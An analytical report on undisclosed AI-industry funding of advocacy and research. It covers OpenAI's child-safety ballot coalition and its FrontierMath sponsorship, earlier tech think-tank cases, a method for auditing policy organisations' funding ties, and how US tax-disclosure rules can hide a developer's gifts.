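OpenAI had a direct interest in the measure's rules on liability. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group that opposed the measure, points out that at least seven families had sued the company over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. It argues that the measure would have limited families' ability to sue. On the day the coalition launched, EPIC announced that it had joined other groups in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure.

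Several reports focus on a different interest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also chairs World, whose identity checks could help platforms comply with age rules. Zukas presents this as a central motive. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* is more careful and notes that there is no evidence of wrongdoing. The measure would have created demand for age checks in general, and World would have had to compete for that business. Zukas writes for a company that sells privacy software and therefore has a commercial interest in debates about online identity.

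Neither interest makes the measure a bad one. Common Sense Media had campaigned for stricter rules before it worked with OpenAI, and it called the joint measure the strongest of its kind in the country. OpenAI later backed a bill on the same subject, Senate Bill 1119, in an August letter to Newsom (OpenAI, 2026). The bill's sponsors included Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill Newsom had vetoed. In the letter, OpenAI openly took credit for "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act". The partner groups' complaint was about the coalition's emails, and it would still apply even if the policy was good.

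OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment before publication. Two months after the *Standard*'s report, the company published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), a general statement on its political work that did not mention the coalition. The company wrote that groups working on AI should be honest about whom they represent and should not use "tactics like astroturfing", meaning campaigns that a company organises to look like a public movement. It promised to make its own case "directly, transparently, and in our own name".

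Tom Lyon, who studies corporate political influence at the University of Michigan, had reviewed the coalition's website for the *Standard* and said that it fitted the "classic definition of astroturfing". If he is right, OpenAI had recently used the tactic that its statement condemned. OpenAI also wrote in the statement, "We also haven't made any donations to political candidates or campaigns." It had already paid for a committee that campaigned for a ballot measure, so this can be true only if "campaigns" means candidates' campaigns.

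The coalition counts as a front group because OpenAI's lawyers created it, OpenAI paid for it, and its website disclosed neither fact. But OpenAI hid its role much less carefully than Philip Morris hid its own in its science coalition in 1993. OpenAI put its name on the state form and on the measure itself. Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* also summarises a report by the local television station NBC Bay Area, which described OpenAI as "joining forces" with the coalition. The report disclosed the connection but gave the impression that the coalition had existed without OpenAI.

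### FrontierMath

OpenAI also funded FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to test AI models, and some contributors did not know about the funding. The problems are unpublished because a model trained on the answers could score well without solving anything. Epoch did not name OpenAI as the funder when it announced the collection in November 2024.

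In December OpenAI announced a new model, o3, that had solved about 25% of the problems. The previous best score was 2%. Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a version of its paper dated December 20, but many of the mathematicians who had written the problems still did not know about that support.

The tie attracted wide attention in January 2025 after an Epoch contractor wrote about it on the forum LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The Decoder reported that, according to the post, more than 60 mathematicians had helped without knowing of OpenAI's involvement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use them. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal" and advised readers to examine OpenAI's performance claims closely.

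Epoch then published the terms. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes them as follows:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- It has the solutions to all but 50. For those 50 it receives only the questions.
- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else.
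- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission before it could name the company publicly.

OpenAI could therefore see the answers to 250 of the 300 problems, while its competitors could see none. Epoch meant to use the 50 withheld solutions for an independent test, but it was still finalising that set when it published the terms, so the safeguard was not ready when OpenAI announced o3's score. OpenAI's access to the answers does not prove that it trained o3 on them, but it is why people reading about the score in December needed to know who owned the test.

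Epoch explained that good test problems are expensive and that it had approached several possible funders. It asked OpenAI for permission to disclose the tie before the November announcement, but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote under the LessWrong post that the organisation had made a mistake and "should have negotiated harder" to be open with contributors.

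Besiroglu also wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the problems. Epoch later stated that nothing in the agreement stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if Epoch could mention a sponsor but not name OpenAI. The contract would then explain why the public did not hear OpenAI's name in November, but Epoch was itself at fault for not telling many mathematicians that there was a sponsor at all.

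The information could have affected their decisions. Some mathematicians might write problems for a neutral test but refuse to write them for a company that could use them to improve or advertise its products. They could no longer make that choice once they had handed over their work.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. Its statement also named the technology investor Nat Friedman as the funder of a pilot version. Epoch has since listed its projects for AI developers on its website.

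This is a case of late disclosure. Epoch and OpenAI made the partnership public themselves, several weeks after the launch, but Epoch did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the answers until people complained. Readers can object to that without thinking the problems were bad. Still, Epoch's frank account of the contract is more than most organisations publish about their funders.

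### Older cases: New America and the American Edge Project

The best-known dispute over a technology company's funding of a think tank arose in 2017 at New America, in Washington. Since 1999, New America had received more than $21 million from Google, its chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation. Its Open Markets team, led by Barry Lynn, argued that large technology companies had become monopolies.

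In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Lynn published a statement on New America's website praising the fine. In August the *New York Times* reported that Schmidt had expressed his displeasure to New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, and that she had then told Lynn that his team would have to leave. Slaughter denied that Google had influenced the decision and blamed Lynn's failure to cooperate with colleagues. Google also denied any part in it. Lynn's team became a separate organisation, the Open Markets Institute.

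New America named Google among its funders on its website, so the funding was not hidden. The case is still serious because it casts doubt on New America's independence in practice. The appearance of Lynn's statement is evidence of some independence, but his team's departure soon afterwards is evidence against it. Even outsiders who knew about every dollar could not tell whether Slaughter acted because of Google or because of Lynn.

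The American Edge Project more closely resembles the California coalition. In May 2020 the *Washington Post* reported that Facebook, now Meta, was helping to set up the group to oppose stricter regulation of technology companies. Facebook confirmed that it was involved. The group presented itself as a broad coalition and argued that new rules would weaken the United States against China. In 2022 the *Post* reported that the group had worked through small organisations and local business figures to oppose antitrust bills.

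This too was a front group, although the *Post* exposed Facebook's role near the start. Anyone who followed technology policy could have known about that role from 2020, but a person who saw one of the group's advertisements, or an opinion article by a local business owner, probably would not have known.

### Whether OpenAI secretly paid for favourable research

OpenAI funded the child-safety coalition, which wanted endorsements from child-safety advocates, not research. Wilkins does not report that OpenAI paid the groups that joined. Some summaries claim that OpenAI secretly funded research groups, which then published papers in its favour, but this is probably a garbled account of the coalition. Futurism, which published Wilkins' article, called the organisations "Nonprofit Research Groups" in its headline and wrote that OpenAI had been funding "their work", although the article is about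 child-safety advocates.

Wilkins also mentions a separate allegation that OpenAI's own research teams have begun to act as advocates for the industry. Even if true, this is about bias in research that OpenAI produces openly, in papers whose readers can see who employs the researchers. It is not evidence that OpenAI secretly bought research, though a reader who combined it with the headline could easily conclude that.

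Two other cases need a grade: the undisclosed funding of AI reporters at TIME and The Verge, and the 2024 article by 17 researchers, five of whom left out their company roles.

| Case | Kind of work | Who did not know | How the tie came out | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition | Advocacy | Partner groups and website visitors | A newspaper | Front group |
| American Edge Project | Advocacy | Audiences for its campaigns | A newspaper | Front group |
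| FrontierMath | Research | Contributors and the public | OpenAI and Epoch, then a contractor | Late disclosure |
| Reporters at TIME and The Verge | Journalism | Readers | Another news outlet | Undisclosed grant, with an indirect tie |
| Article by 17 researchers | Policy argument | Readers | Other researchers | Late and incomplete disclosure of jobs |
| New America | Research and advocacy | Nobody, since it named Google | Its own website | None |

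None of these cases shows an AI developer secretly paying an outside organisation for a favourable policy paper. Both front groups did advocacy. FrontierMath is the only case here in which a developer paid for outside research without telling everyone involved, and that research produced a set of test problems, not a policy paper. The article by 17 researchers did make a policy argument, but it left out its authors' jobs and companies.

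Google's payments to academics are the nearest precedent. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2017 that the company had paid professors between $5,000 and $400,000 for research that supported its positions on regulation, and that some of them had not disclosed the money. The research mostly concerned competition, copyright and privacy. The case shows that a large technology company has funded policy research in this way, but not that AI developers do so now.

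The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that the practice is rare. The coalition left records because California regulates ballot campaigns, and it relied on partners, who could later complain. FrontierMath became news because OpenAI advertised a record score on it. A private grant to a think tank for a paper on AI liability might leave no such records, and everyone who knew about it could be content to stay quiet.

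For the same reason, OpenAI's role in both main cases does not show that it hides more than its competitors. It is among the most closely watched AI companies, so reporters are more likely to find what it hides. Its opponents need the same scrutiny. According to Ballotpedia, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity filed a California initiative that would have let a state board reverse OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. This could have benefited OpenAI's competitors. The FPPC's list names no contributor to the initiative, but it covers only committees that raised at least $1 million, so it does not rule out funding from a competitor.

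OpenAI has also openly funded research on children and AI. In *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, published in November 2026, it announced $2 million for an international network of scientists who will develop ways to measure AI's risks and benefits for children. Readers of the network's papers may not learn about the funding unless the papers mention it.

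## How an audit of AI policy organisations would work

Newspapers and people close to the projects exposed much of the hidden funding in AI policy, so which cases became public depended partly on luck. An audit would search the same records for every organisation on a fixed list, whatever its views and whoever its funders were. It would have six steps:

1. Choose the organisations by a written rule, before looking at their views or funders.
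2. Collect lists of recipients from funders and lists of donors from recipients.
3. Match the names on the two sets of lists.
4. Record the amount, date and purpose of each tie, and its share of the recipient's budget.
5. Send each organisation its entry and correct any errors.
6. Publish the data and an estimate of the detection rate, which is the share of real funding ties that the search found.

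### Choosing the organisations

An audit's result can depend on which organisations it examines. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for signs that AI companies were gaining undue influence over regulation. Of these, 25 came from a collection that researchers had assembled because the articles concerned such influence, and 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second, and people moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%. An audit that began with think tanks the auditors already suspected could exaggerate industry influence in the same way.

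Shulman and colleagues had this problem in 2007, when they chose their 43 ExxonMobil grantees partly for what the groups had published. The Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, did better with its Think Tank Funding Tracker, a database of money going to 50 American think tanks. According to the institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, it started from an outside ranking of the most influential think tanks, then replaced the foreign ones with American think tanks that work on foreign policy. Its only stated criterion for the replacements, a similarly high profile, left more room for choice than a stricter rule would have.

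An auditor could cover every non-government organisation that testified to Congress about AI or commented on a federal AI proposal in the past two years. This would capture groups on all sides of the debate, including some with no funding from AI developers, which the auditor needs for comparison. It would miss groups that only brief officials in private.

### Collecting and matching the records

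The auditor would need both funders' and recipients' lists, because either can omit ties that the other shows. The American Enterprise Institute names no donors on its website or in its annual reports, and Quincy gives it a transparency score of zero, but Google includes the institute in its 2025 list of groups it supports. Recipients' lists can reveal funding from companies that publish no list. Carnegie Endowment's *Technology and International Affairs* names Facebook, Microsoft and Open Philanthropy among its donors. The auditor would also use tax forms and other official records, as ExxonSecrets did.

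An auditor would need to match the names of funders and recipients carefully. Open Philanthropy is now Coefficient Giving. Carnegie lists Facebook and WhatsApp separately, although Meta owns both. It also lists Ruth Porat, an executive at Google's parent company, and an auditor should not record her personal gift as one from Google. Google's own list uses "CSI" for both the Common Sense Institute and the Coalition of Service Industries, and a careless auditor could also confuse the institute with Common Sense Media. For Columbia, Georgetown and several other universities, Google names only the university, so outsiders can't tell which research centre got the money.

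### Recording each tie

Many think tanks publish donations as ranges instead of exact amounts. Quincy records the lowest figure in each range, so its totals are minimums. The top category for corporate members of the Council on Foreign Relations starts at $100,000, and Quincy points out that it would also include a gift of $10 million.

Minimums can also mislead about trends. According to a *Financial Times* analysis summarised in Protothema's *FT* (2022), gifts from Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple to four foreign policy think tanks rose from at least $625,000 in 2017–18 to at least $1.2 million in 2019–20. If such totals come from ranges, a small increase can look large. A company that raises its gift from $99,000 to $100,000 might move from a category that starts at $50,000 to one that starts at $100,000, which would double its recorded minimum.

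If a funding list gives no amount, the auditor should leave the amount blank. Google's support for the American Enterprise Institute, for example, would still count as a tie, but readers would know that outsiders cannot tell whether it pays for 0.1% or 10% of the institute's budget.

An auditor should keep every version of a gift's stated purpose, with its date, because the stated purpose may change after the first announcement. Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group, to support public education about AI and promote safeguards. Many people assumed the money could help elect candidates. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic revealed the restrictions on the gift only after a journalist asked whether it complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

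### Letting organisations correct the record

Quincy contacted all 50 think tanks in its database and invited them to add information or explain why they did not disclose their donors. This step can catch errors in a funder's own list. The Future of Music Coalition told the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, that Google had kept naming it as a recipient after the funding ended in 2016, and the watchdog added a note to its *Find Out Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding*.

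Pass-through funders cause more serious mistakes, because a grant to a charity that houses many projects does not prove that the money reached any particular one. In July 2016 a newspaper's technology blog suggested that the Gates and Hewlett foundations might have paid for a campaign critical of Google. It described the watchdog behind the campaign as a project of the New Venture Fund, one such charity. The Chronicle of Philanthropy repeated the suggestion and then published a *Correction* (2016).

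Contacting organisations can also change what they disclose. Transparify, which rates think tanks on whether they name their donors, also contacted them directly. According to CMI's *Promoting transparency among nonprofit organizations*, this combination persuaded dozens of think tanks to publish their funding sources. An auditor who plans to contact organisations should first save a copy of each one's website. Otherwise the results will make the organisations look more open than they were when policymakers read their work.

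### The social media research audit

The closest precedent in the technology sector is an audit of academic papers. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined research on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. It identified 295 papers by 1,210 authors using OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research.

They then checked whether each author had received funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, worked for one of them or collaborated with its employees. They counted these ties only if they fell within the period for which the journal asks authors to declare competing interests, which is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. The team verified every funding and employment tie by hand against sources other than OpenAlex.

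| What the team looked for | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| A company employee among the authors | 8% |
| A declared competing interest | 13% |
| A tie that readers could identify anywhere in the paper | 20% |
| A tie found in any public source | 49% |

Fewer than half of the papers with ties therefore disclosed them. The team also found ties for 42% of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests.

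Only 21% of individual authors had a tie, but a paper counts as tied if any one of its authors has one. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration, and authors with six or more of these papers almost always had a tie.

The team also identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers. About a third of the editors had ties, and none of the papers disclosed those ties. Of the few peer reviewers who had agreed to be named, 30% had recent ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate from these figures that about 80% of the papers had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer. That estimate is less certain than the 49% figure because it assumes anonymous reviewers resemble the named ones.

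Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. This fits industrial selection, but the team could not tell whether companies had changed researchers' interests or chosen researchers whose interests already suited them.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues define a tie broadly. Collaboration was the most common kind, and a past tie to Microsoft counts even in a paper about Twitter. They reply that authors should disclose ties to competitors of the company they study. But unpaid collaboration, such as writing a paper with a Meta researcher, would not count as a funding tie in an audit of policy organisations, so such an audit is unlikely to produce a figure near 49%.

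The team withheld its data because the records would identify individual scientists, so outsiders can't check particular ties. Think tanks have a weaker claim to privacy than individuals, so an audit of them could publish nearly all of its data.

### Why dividing by 0.14 gives the wrong answer

Bak-Coleman and colleagues could test how complete the public records of editors' funding were, because some academics post CVs that list their grants. Funding statements in papers and companies' lists of award winners revealed only 14% of the years in which a given company had funded an editor, with a plausible range of 5% to 25%. Meta accounted for 61% of the years missing from these sources and Google for 32%.

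If the search found only 14% of the funding, dividing the 49% of papers by 0.14 would not correct for the missing funding, and would give an impossible 350%. The 14% counts years of funding, while the 49% counts papers with at least one tie.

An invented example illustrates the difference. In both rows the search finds one funded year out of seven, or 14%.

| Who received the money | Funded years found | Funded researchers found |
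|---|---|---|
| One researcher, for seven years | 1 of 7 | 1 of 1 |
| Seven researchers, for one year each | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Social media research looks more like the first row, since a small group of scientists has most of the long relationships with companies. Many of the missing years may belong to people the search had already linked to a company, so finding those years would add few new papers to the total.

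The 14% also covers only funding. Collaboration is easier to find than funding because it leaves a published paper. The editors had more ties than authors did, so they may not be typical of them. The 49% is probably too low, but the CV check can't show by how much.

An auditor would need to take similar care with a gap in Meta's records. In their 2025 paper on industry influence, Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who received its grants or fellowships. A search of OpenAlex found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. Some award winners probably failed to mention the money, but the two figures can't be compared directly because one is a count of people and the other a count of papers. A winner might have published several papers from a grant or none, and several winners might have written one paper together.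 An auditor would have to match each award to the work it paid for. Even a perfect match would miss informal grants, which the blog leaves out.

### Estimating the detection rate for think tanks

A few think tanks publish nearly complete donor lists. The Stimson Center, for example, gives exact amounts for almost all of its donors. An auditor could search every other public record for gifts to these organisations, then count how many of the listed gifts the search found.

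Suppose 20 open organisations list 50 gifts from AI developers, worth $10 million in total, and 16 of the 20 received at least one. The search finds 15 of the gifts, worth $7 million in total, at 12 organisations. The detection rates are then 30% for gifts, 70% for money and 75% for funded organisations. An auditor should publish all three, so that nobody repeats the mistake of dividing one kind of count by another. The rates would probably be lower for secretive organisations, which the test can't include.

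An audit could also estimate how many funded organisations are missing from all the lists, using a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have missed. Suppose funders' lists name 40 organisations with developer money, recipients' lists name 30, and 20 organisations appear on both. The funders' lists then include two-thirds of the organisations on the recipients' lists. If they also include two-thirds of all funded organisations, the true number is 60, although the lists together name only 50.

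The estimate of 60 is reliable only if a payment's appearance on one list has no effect on its chance of appearing on the other. When a developer and a think tank both want to keep a payment quiet, it will be missing from both lists, and the estimate would then be too low.

Even published donor lists have gaps. Quincy found that the 50 think tanks it studied received at least $14 million in anonymous gifts in 2023. Brookings lets some individuals and foundations stay anonymous, but not companies. An AI developer that gave money should therefore appear on Brookings's list, but the developer's founder might not.

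### What developers publish

Four conditions allowed researchers to document ExxonMobil's network so well. The company published its grants, its records alone covered a large network, scientists had largely settled the question the groups disputed, and courts, legislatures and archives later released internal papers. These conditions hold only partly for AI policy.

ExxonMobil's lists were much more detailed than those of Google and Microsoft.

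| List | Who is on it | Amounts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil, 2002 | Policy organisations that received $5,000 or more | Exact | Given for some grants |
| Google, 2025 | Groups that received the largest sums from its US policy team | None | None |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2024 | Trade associations | In ranges | Only the part spent on non-deductible costs, such as lobbying |

Google's list has several hundred names, including New America and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which was the largest recipient in the 2007 ExxonMobil study. Several of the groups work mainly on AI, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and charities.

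According to Google's *Transparency*, the list covers only the "most substantial contributions" from the US policy team, so a grant from another part of the company might not appear. Google does not define "substantial". Common Dreams (2013) reported that Google had published such lists since at least 2010 but had left out the American Legislative Exchange Council, which it was funding at the time.

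A company can also change a voluntary list without telling anyone. In early 2025 Google removed some groups from its list but still labelled it a 2024 document, according to the Tech Transparency Project. One was the National Network to End Domestic Violence, which Google said it had given $75,000 in 2024. The network is back on the 2025 list. An auditor who checked the website only once could have missed that tie, so the auditor should save copies of the list at regular intervals.

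Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY24* gives more detail about money. It puts the company's payment to the US Chamber of Commerce between $500,000 and $999,999, of which $283,500 went on non-deductible costs. But it covers trade associations, not think tanks. Microsoft promises in *Guiding Participation in Public Policy Process US* to update the list every year, but in June 2026 the newest list on its *Public policy engagement* page was for fiscal 2024, which had ended two years earlier.

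Facebook and Amazon have also published lists of groups they fund. OpenAI and Anthropic have announced individual gifts. An auditor can record these, but an announcement of one gift doesn't show how many others there were.

### Several funders and an unsettled question

ExxonMobil was not the only company that paid opponents of climate policy, but its records alone covered a large network of them. In AI policy, the funders include several large developers, their investors, and philanthropies such as Coefficient Giving, and they often want different laws. Many organisations take money from more than one of them. The Tech Transparency Project found 58 groups that Google, Facebook and Amazon had all funded between 2015 and 2021. If one of these groups opposed a bill, its list of funders would not show which company, if any, had influenced it.

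Google also funds both the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, so Google funding is a poor guide to an organisation's views. But this variety would let an auditor compare groups whose funders want stricter rules with groups whose funders want lighter ones, which ExxonMobil's list did not allow.

A bigger obstacle is that experts lack a strong consensus on how dangerous advanced AI will become, or on whether a licence requirement would make it safer. Shulman and colleagues had such a consensus on global warming and could check a group's statements against it. An auditor who labelled one side's AI papers as misinformation would be taking a side in the dispute. The auditor can still check narrower claims, such as what a bill requires, and record each group's position without grading it.

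Even recording is hard when the categories call for judgement. Birhane and colleagues had two researchers independently label each article using a list of 27 mechanisms of influence, such as "hyping technologies" and "undermining risks/harms". The two chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped the labels they could not agree on. Funding ties are easier to record consistently, because whether a payment was made is a question of fact. If an auditor also wants to classify positions, the people doing so should not know who funded each paper.

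### Internal documents and Anthropic's stock market filing

Internal papers from technology companies have become public, but mostly on other subjects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe documents that four Meta employees gave to Congress, alleging that the company had hidden research on risks to children. Frances Haugen, a former employee, had earlier leaked Meta's research on the mental health of teenagers who use Instagram. Like Exxon's early climate studies, these papers don't show what the company wanted from the think tanks it paid. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of that company's early emails public, but they mainly concern who would control it.

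Freedom of information requests may be more productive. Birhane and colleagues cite documents on the European Union's AI rules obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group concluded from them that companies had used direct pressure, covert groups and industry-funded experts to weaken the rules. Such requests can produce evidence of coordination, like Myron Ebell's email to the White House. But they cover only documents that officials hold, so they would not reveal a private letter between a developer and a think tank.

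Anthropic's stock market filing in October 2026 gave outsiders a detailed view of the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) drew ten main lessons from the filing, on subjects such as the company's finances and who controls it, but none concerned grants to policy organisations. This is unsurprising, because such grants are tiny compared with the rest of the business. Transformer puts Anthropic's payments to Public First Action at $40 million, about 0.03% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says the company had on hand. ExxonMobil's shares were also publicly traded, and researchers still had to rely on its giving reports to trace its grants.

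Anthropic's IPO filing is useful as evidence of the company's interests. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors its stance on safety could bring it extra scrutiny or unfavourable regulation. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) compares the filing with the company's record, which includes opposing one California safety bill in 2024 and later endorsing a weaker one. An auditor needs this kind of information to judge whether funded work favours a developer, because a company that calls for regulation may still oppose a particular bill.

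### Existing trackers

Quincy's Think Tank Funding Tracker is the best model for an AI audit, although it covers different money. The database, last updated in March 2026, tracks funding from foreign governments, the US government and defence contractors. Gifts from OpenAI or Anthropic would not be included unless the company became a large enough defence contractor. Quincy chose these groups partly because it opposes what it calls a militarised foreign policy. It is open about this, but an auditor's views can still determine which funders get attention. An AI audit that covered developers but ignored philanthropies, or the reverse, would have the same weakness.

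Quincy also scores each think tank's openness on a five-point scale, using criteria such as whether its donor list is free of large anonymous gifts and updated every year. It rated 18 of the 50 as almost completely opaque. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) reports a worse result from a survey, in which only 35% of the North American think tanks that replied disclosed their funding sources. The figures differ partly because Quincy looked at prominent organisations, while the survey covered whoever answered.

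Transparify worked on a larger scale, and its *How Transparent are Think Tanks about Who Funds Them 2015* (2015) covered 169 think tanks in 47 countries. But it rated only whether they named their donors. *What is think tank transparency?* explains that Transparify did not examine whether the donors disclosed their own funding sources, so a think tank could score well while a pass-through funder hid the original source. According to Quincy, Transparify last updated its ratings in 2018.

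The Tech Transparency Project's database comes closest to the subject of AI. It combines the lists that Google, Facebook and Amazon published between 2015 and 2021, and names 771 organisations. Anyone can download the data. However, the database has every gap in the companies' lists and shows only whether a group received money. It also predates most of the current spending on AI policy. Transformer's tracker is more recent and specific to AI, but it covers political spending, not research grants.

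Birhane and colleagues provide a list of what to look for, which is useful when designing an audit. They counted 249 instances of influence in 100 news articles, but say they did not measure how much influence companies have. The count depends on what journalists choose to cover. It is also not a count of funding ties, because paying for research is only one of the 27 mechanisms, and many of the most frequent ones involved companies breaking or misreading existing laws.

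Cost may be the hardest problem for all these projects. For *The Ratings*, Who Funds You? assessed as many British think tanks as possible from 2019 to 2024, then cut back for lack of resources. It now concentrates on the most influential organisations and those with the worst records. That is a sensible use of a small budget, but the newer ratings can't show whether think tanks in general are becoming more open.

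### Who pays the auditor

In 2016 the Google Transparency Project, run by a new watchdog called the Campaign for Accountability, began publishing reports on Google's influence. The watchdog refused to say who paid for them. After a tip, a journalist asked Google's rival Oracle, which was suing Google at the time. Oracle confirmed that it was "absolutely a contributor (one of many)" (Roberts 2016, *Oracle Is Funding a New Anti-Google Group*). Microsoft said it was not a contributor, and the watchdog would not name the other contributors.

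Oracle funded a second critic of large technology companies, the Internet Accountability Project, which had likewise refused to name its backers. The South China Morning Post's *Oracle funding dark money group Internet Accountability Project to fight big tech* reports that the gift was between $25,000 and $99,999.

In 2017 the Campaign for Accountability published a list of hundreds of academic papers that it linked to Google's money. Google called the report "highly misleading", according to Fortune (2017). Google complained in *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research* that the watchdog had attributed to it any work supported by an organisation, such as a trade association, that Google belonged to or had ever donated to. Google added that some of the listed academics had criticised it, and that the watchdog was hiding its own donors.

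The first complaint is the most important because it affects the count. An audit should list papers that a trade association paid for separately from those that Google funded directly. The complaint about critical academics is weaker, since funding can shift a field even if some recipients disagree with the funder. Google was right that a watchdog should name its donors, because Oracle's money gave this watchdog a reason to examine Google and not Oracle.

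Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2025) shows that the organisation was still running the project in August 2025, under the broader name Tech Transparency Project. The project's database of companies' lists remains useful because readers can check each entry against what the companies published.

Other auditors have disclosed more about themselves. Birhane and colleagues name their lab's funders, which include the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative. Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclose that Google and Meta paid for conference lodging for some of them, and that one of them was named on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received none of the money. Quincy applied its own test to itself and gave itself four points out of five.

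An audit of AI policy organisations would face suspicion whoever paid for it, from developers if Coefficient did and from their critics if OpenAI or Meta did. Money from both sides would help, but the auditor should also publish its rule for choosing organisations before accepting any money, and list its own funders in the same format as those of the organisations it audits. A sceptical reader could then repeat the search and check whether the auditor had treated its own donors more leniently.

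## What present disclosure law reveals and misses

An auditor can search only published records. Most donor lists are voluntary, and organisations can shorten or withdraw them. American law requires a smaller set of records, mainly tax returns, lobbying reports and election filings.

Suppose an AI developer wants to give $1 million to a think tank that is a public charity. The company sends the money on March 2, 2026, and everyone involved keeps accounts by calendar year. What outsiders can learn about the payment depends on the route it takes.

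### The think tank's tax return

Most larger American nonprofits file a yearly return called Form 990. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990* (2025), the completed form is generally open to the public. Donors' names go on an attachment called Schedule B, which has different rules on public access.

The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) require a 501(c)(3) charity to list everyone who gave $5,000 or more during the year. But only private foundations and section 527 political organisations must disclose the names publicly. Other nonprofits may remove names and addresses from the public copy and leave the amounts. A reader of the think tank's return could therefore see a $1 million gift without learning the donor's name.

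Sometimes even the IRS doesn't learn a donor's name. A charity with broad public support has to list on its IRS form only donors who gave more than 2% of its contributions for the year. A think tank that raised $60 million would have a threshold of $1.2 million, so it could leave out a donor who gave $1 million.

The return also comes late. The think tank's return for 2026 is due on May 17, 2027, about 14 months after the payment. If it takes the automatic six-month extension, the return is due on November 15, about 20 months after the payment. The deadline depends on the accounting year, not the date of the gift, so a gift made at the end of December could appear in less than five months.

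### Six routes for the same $1 million

An AI developer that gives money to a think tank directly, rather than through a foundation, files no public record of the gift. The developer's name becomes public only if the developer or the think tank volunteers it, as ExxonMobil did for the $2.4 million it gave directly in 2002.

A corporate foundation is much more visible. Its Form 990-PF lists each grant's recipient, amount and purpose, and its Schedule B, which is also public, shows that the developer supplied the foundation's money. But a foundation could file its 2025 grants as late as November 16, 2026, according to *Understanding Form 990-PF*, a guide from Tax990, a company that sells filing software.

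The developer could instead put the money into a donor-advised fund and recommend the think tank for a grant. The charity that runs the fund lists the grant on its Form 990 but doesn't say whose account it came from. Under the 2% rule, a charity that takes in $1 billion a year may have to name only donors of more than $20 million to the IRS. The law also sets no deadline for paying the money out, so the think tank might receive it years later.

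If a developer gave the money through a trade association or 501(c)(4) group, that intermediary would list its grant to the think tank in the same way. Readers would see the intermediary's name. They might find the developer on a trade association's membership page, but they couldn't tell how much the developer had paid or whether its money had funded this grant.

Payment for a research contract does not appear on Schedule B, because the IRS does not count fees for services as contributions. The think tank reports the fee as part of its programme income, without naming the client. Free computing is even harder to trace, because charities generally leave donated services and the free use of equipment out of the contributions they report.

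Finally, the developer's founder or an employee could give the $1 million personally. Personal tax returns are confidential, and the think tank can remove the donor's name from its public Schedule B. A gift of company shares might reveal a little more, because charities must describe gifts of property on the form, and the description stays public unless it clearly identifies the donor. A reader might then learn that the think tank had received shares in Anthropic, for example, but not who gave them.

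| Route | Public record | Does it name the developer? | Time after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company grant | Think tank's Form 990, with an amount but no donor | No | 14–20 months |
| Corporate foundation | Foundation's Form 990-PF | Yes | 14–20 months |
| Donor-advised fund | Form 990 of the charity that runs the fund | No, only the charity | 14–20 months if the fund pays out in 2026; otherwise later |
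| Trade association or 501(c)(4) | That organisation's Form 990 | No, only the organisation | 14–20 months if it pays out in 2026; otherwise later |
| Research contract or free computing | Contract: part of an income total on the think tank's Form 990. Computing: usually none | No | Contract: 14–20 months. Computing: never |
| Personal gift from a founder or employee | Think tank's Form 990, with an amount but no donor | No, and it does not name the giver | 14–20 months |

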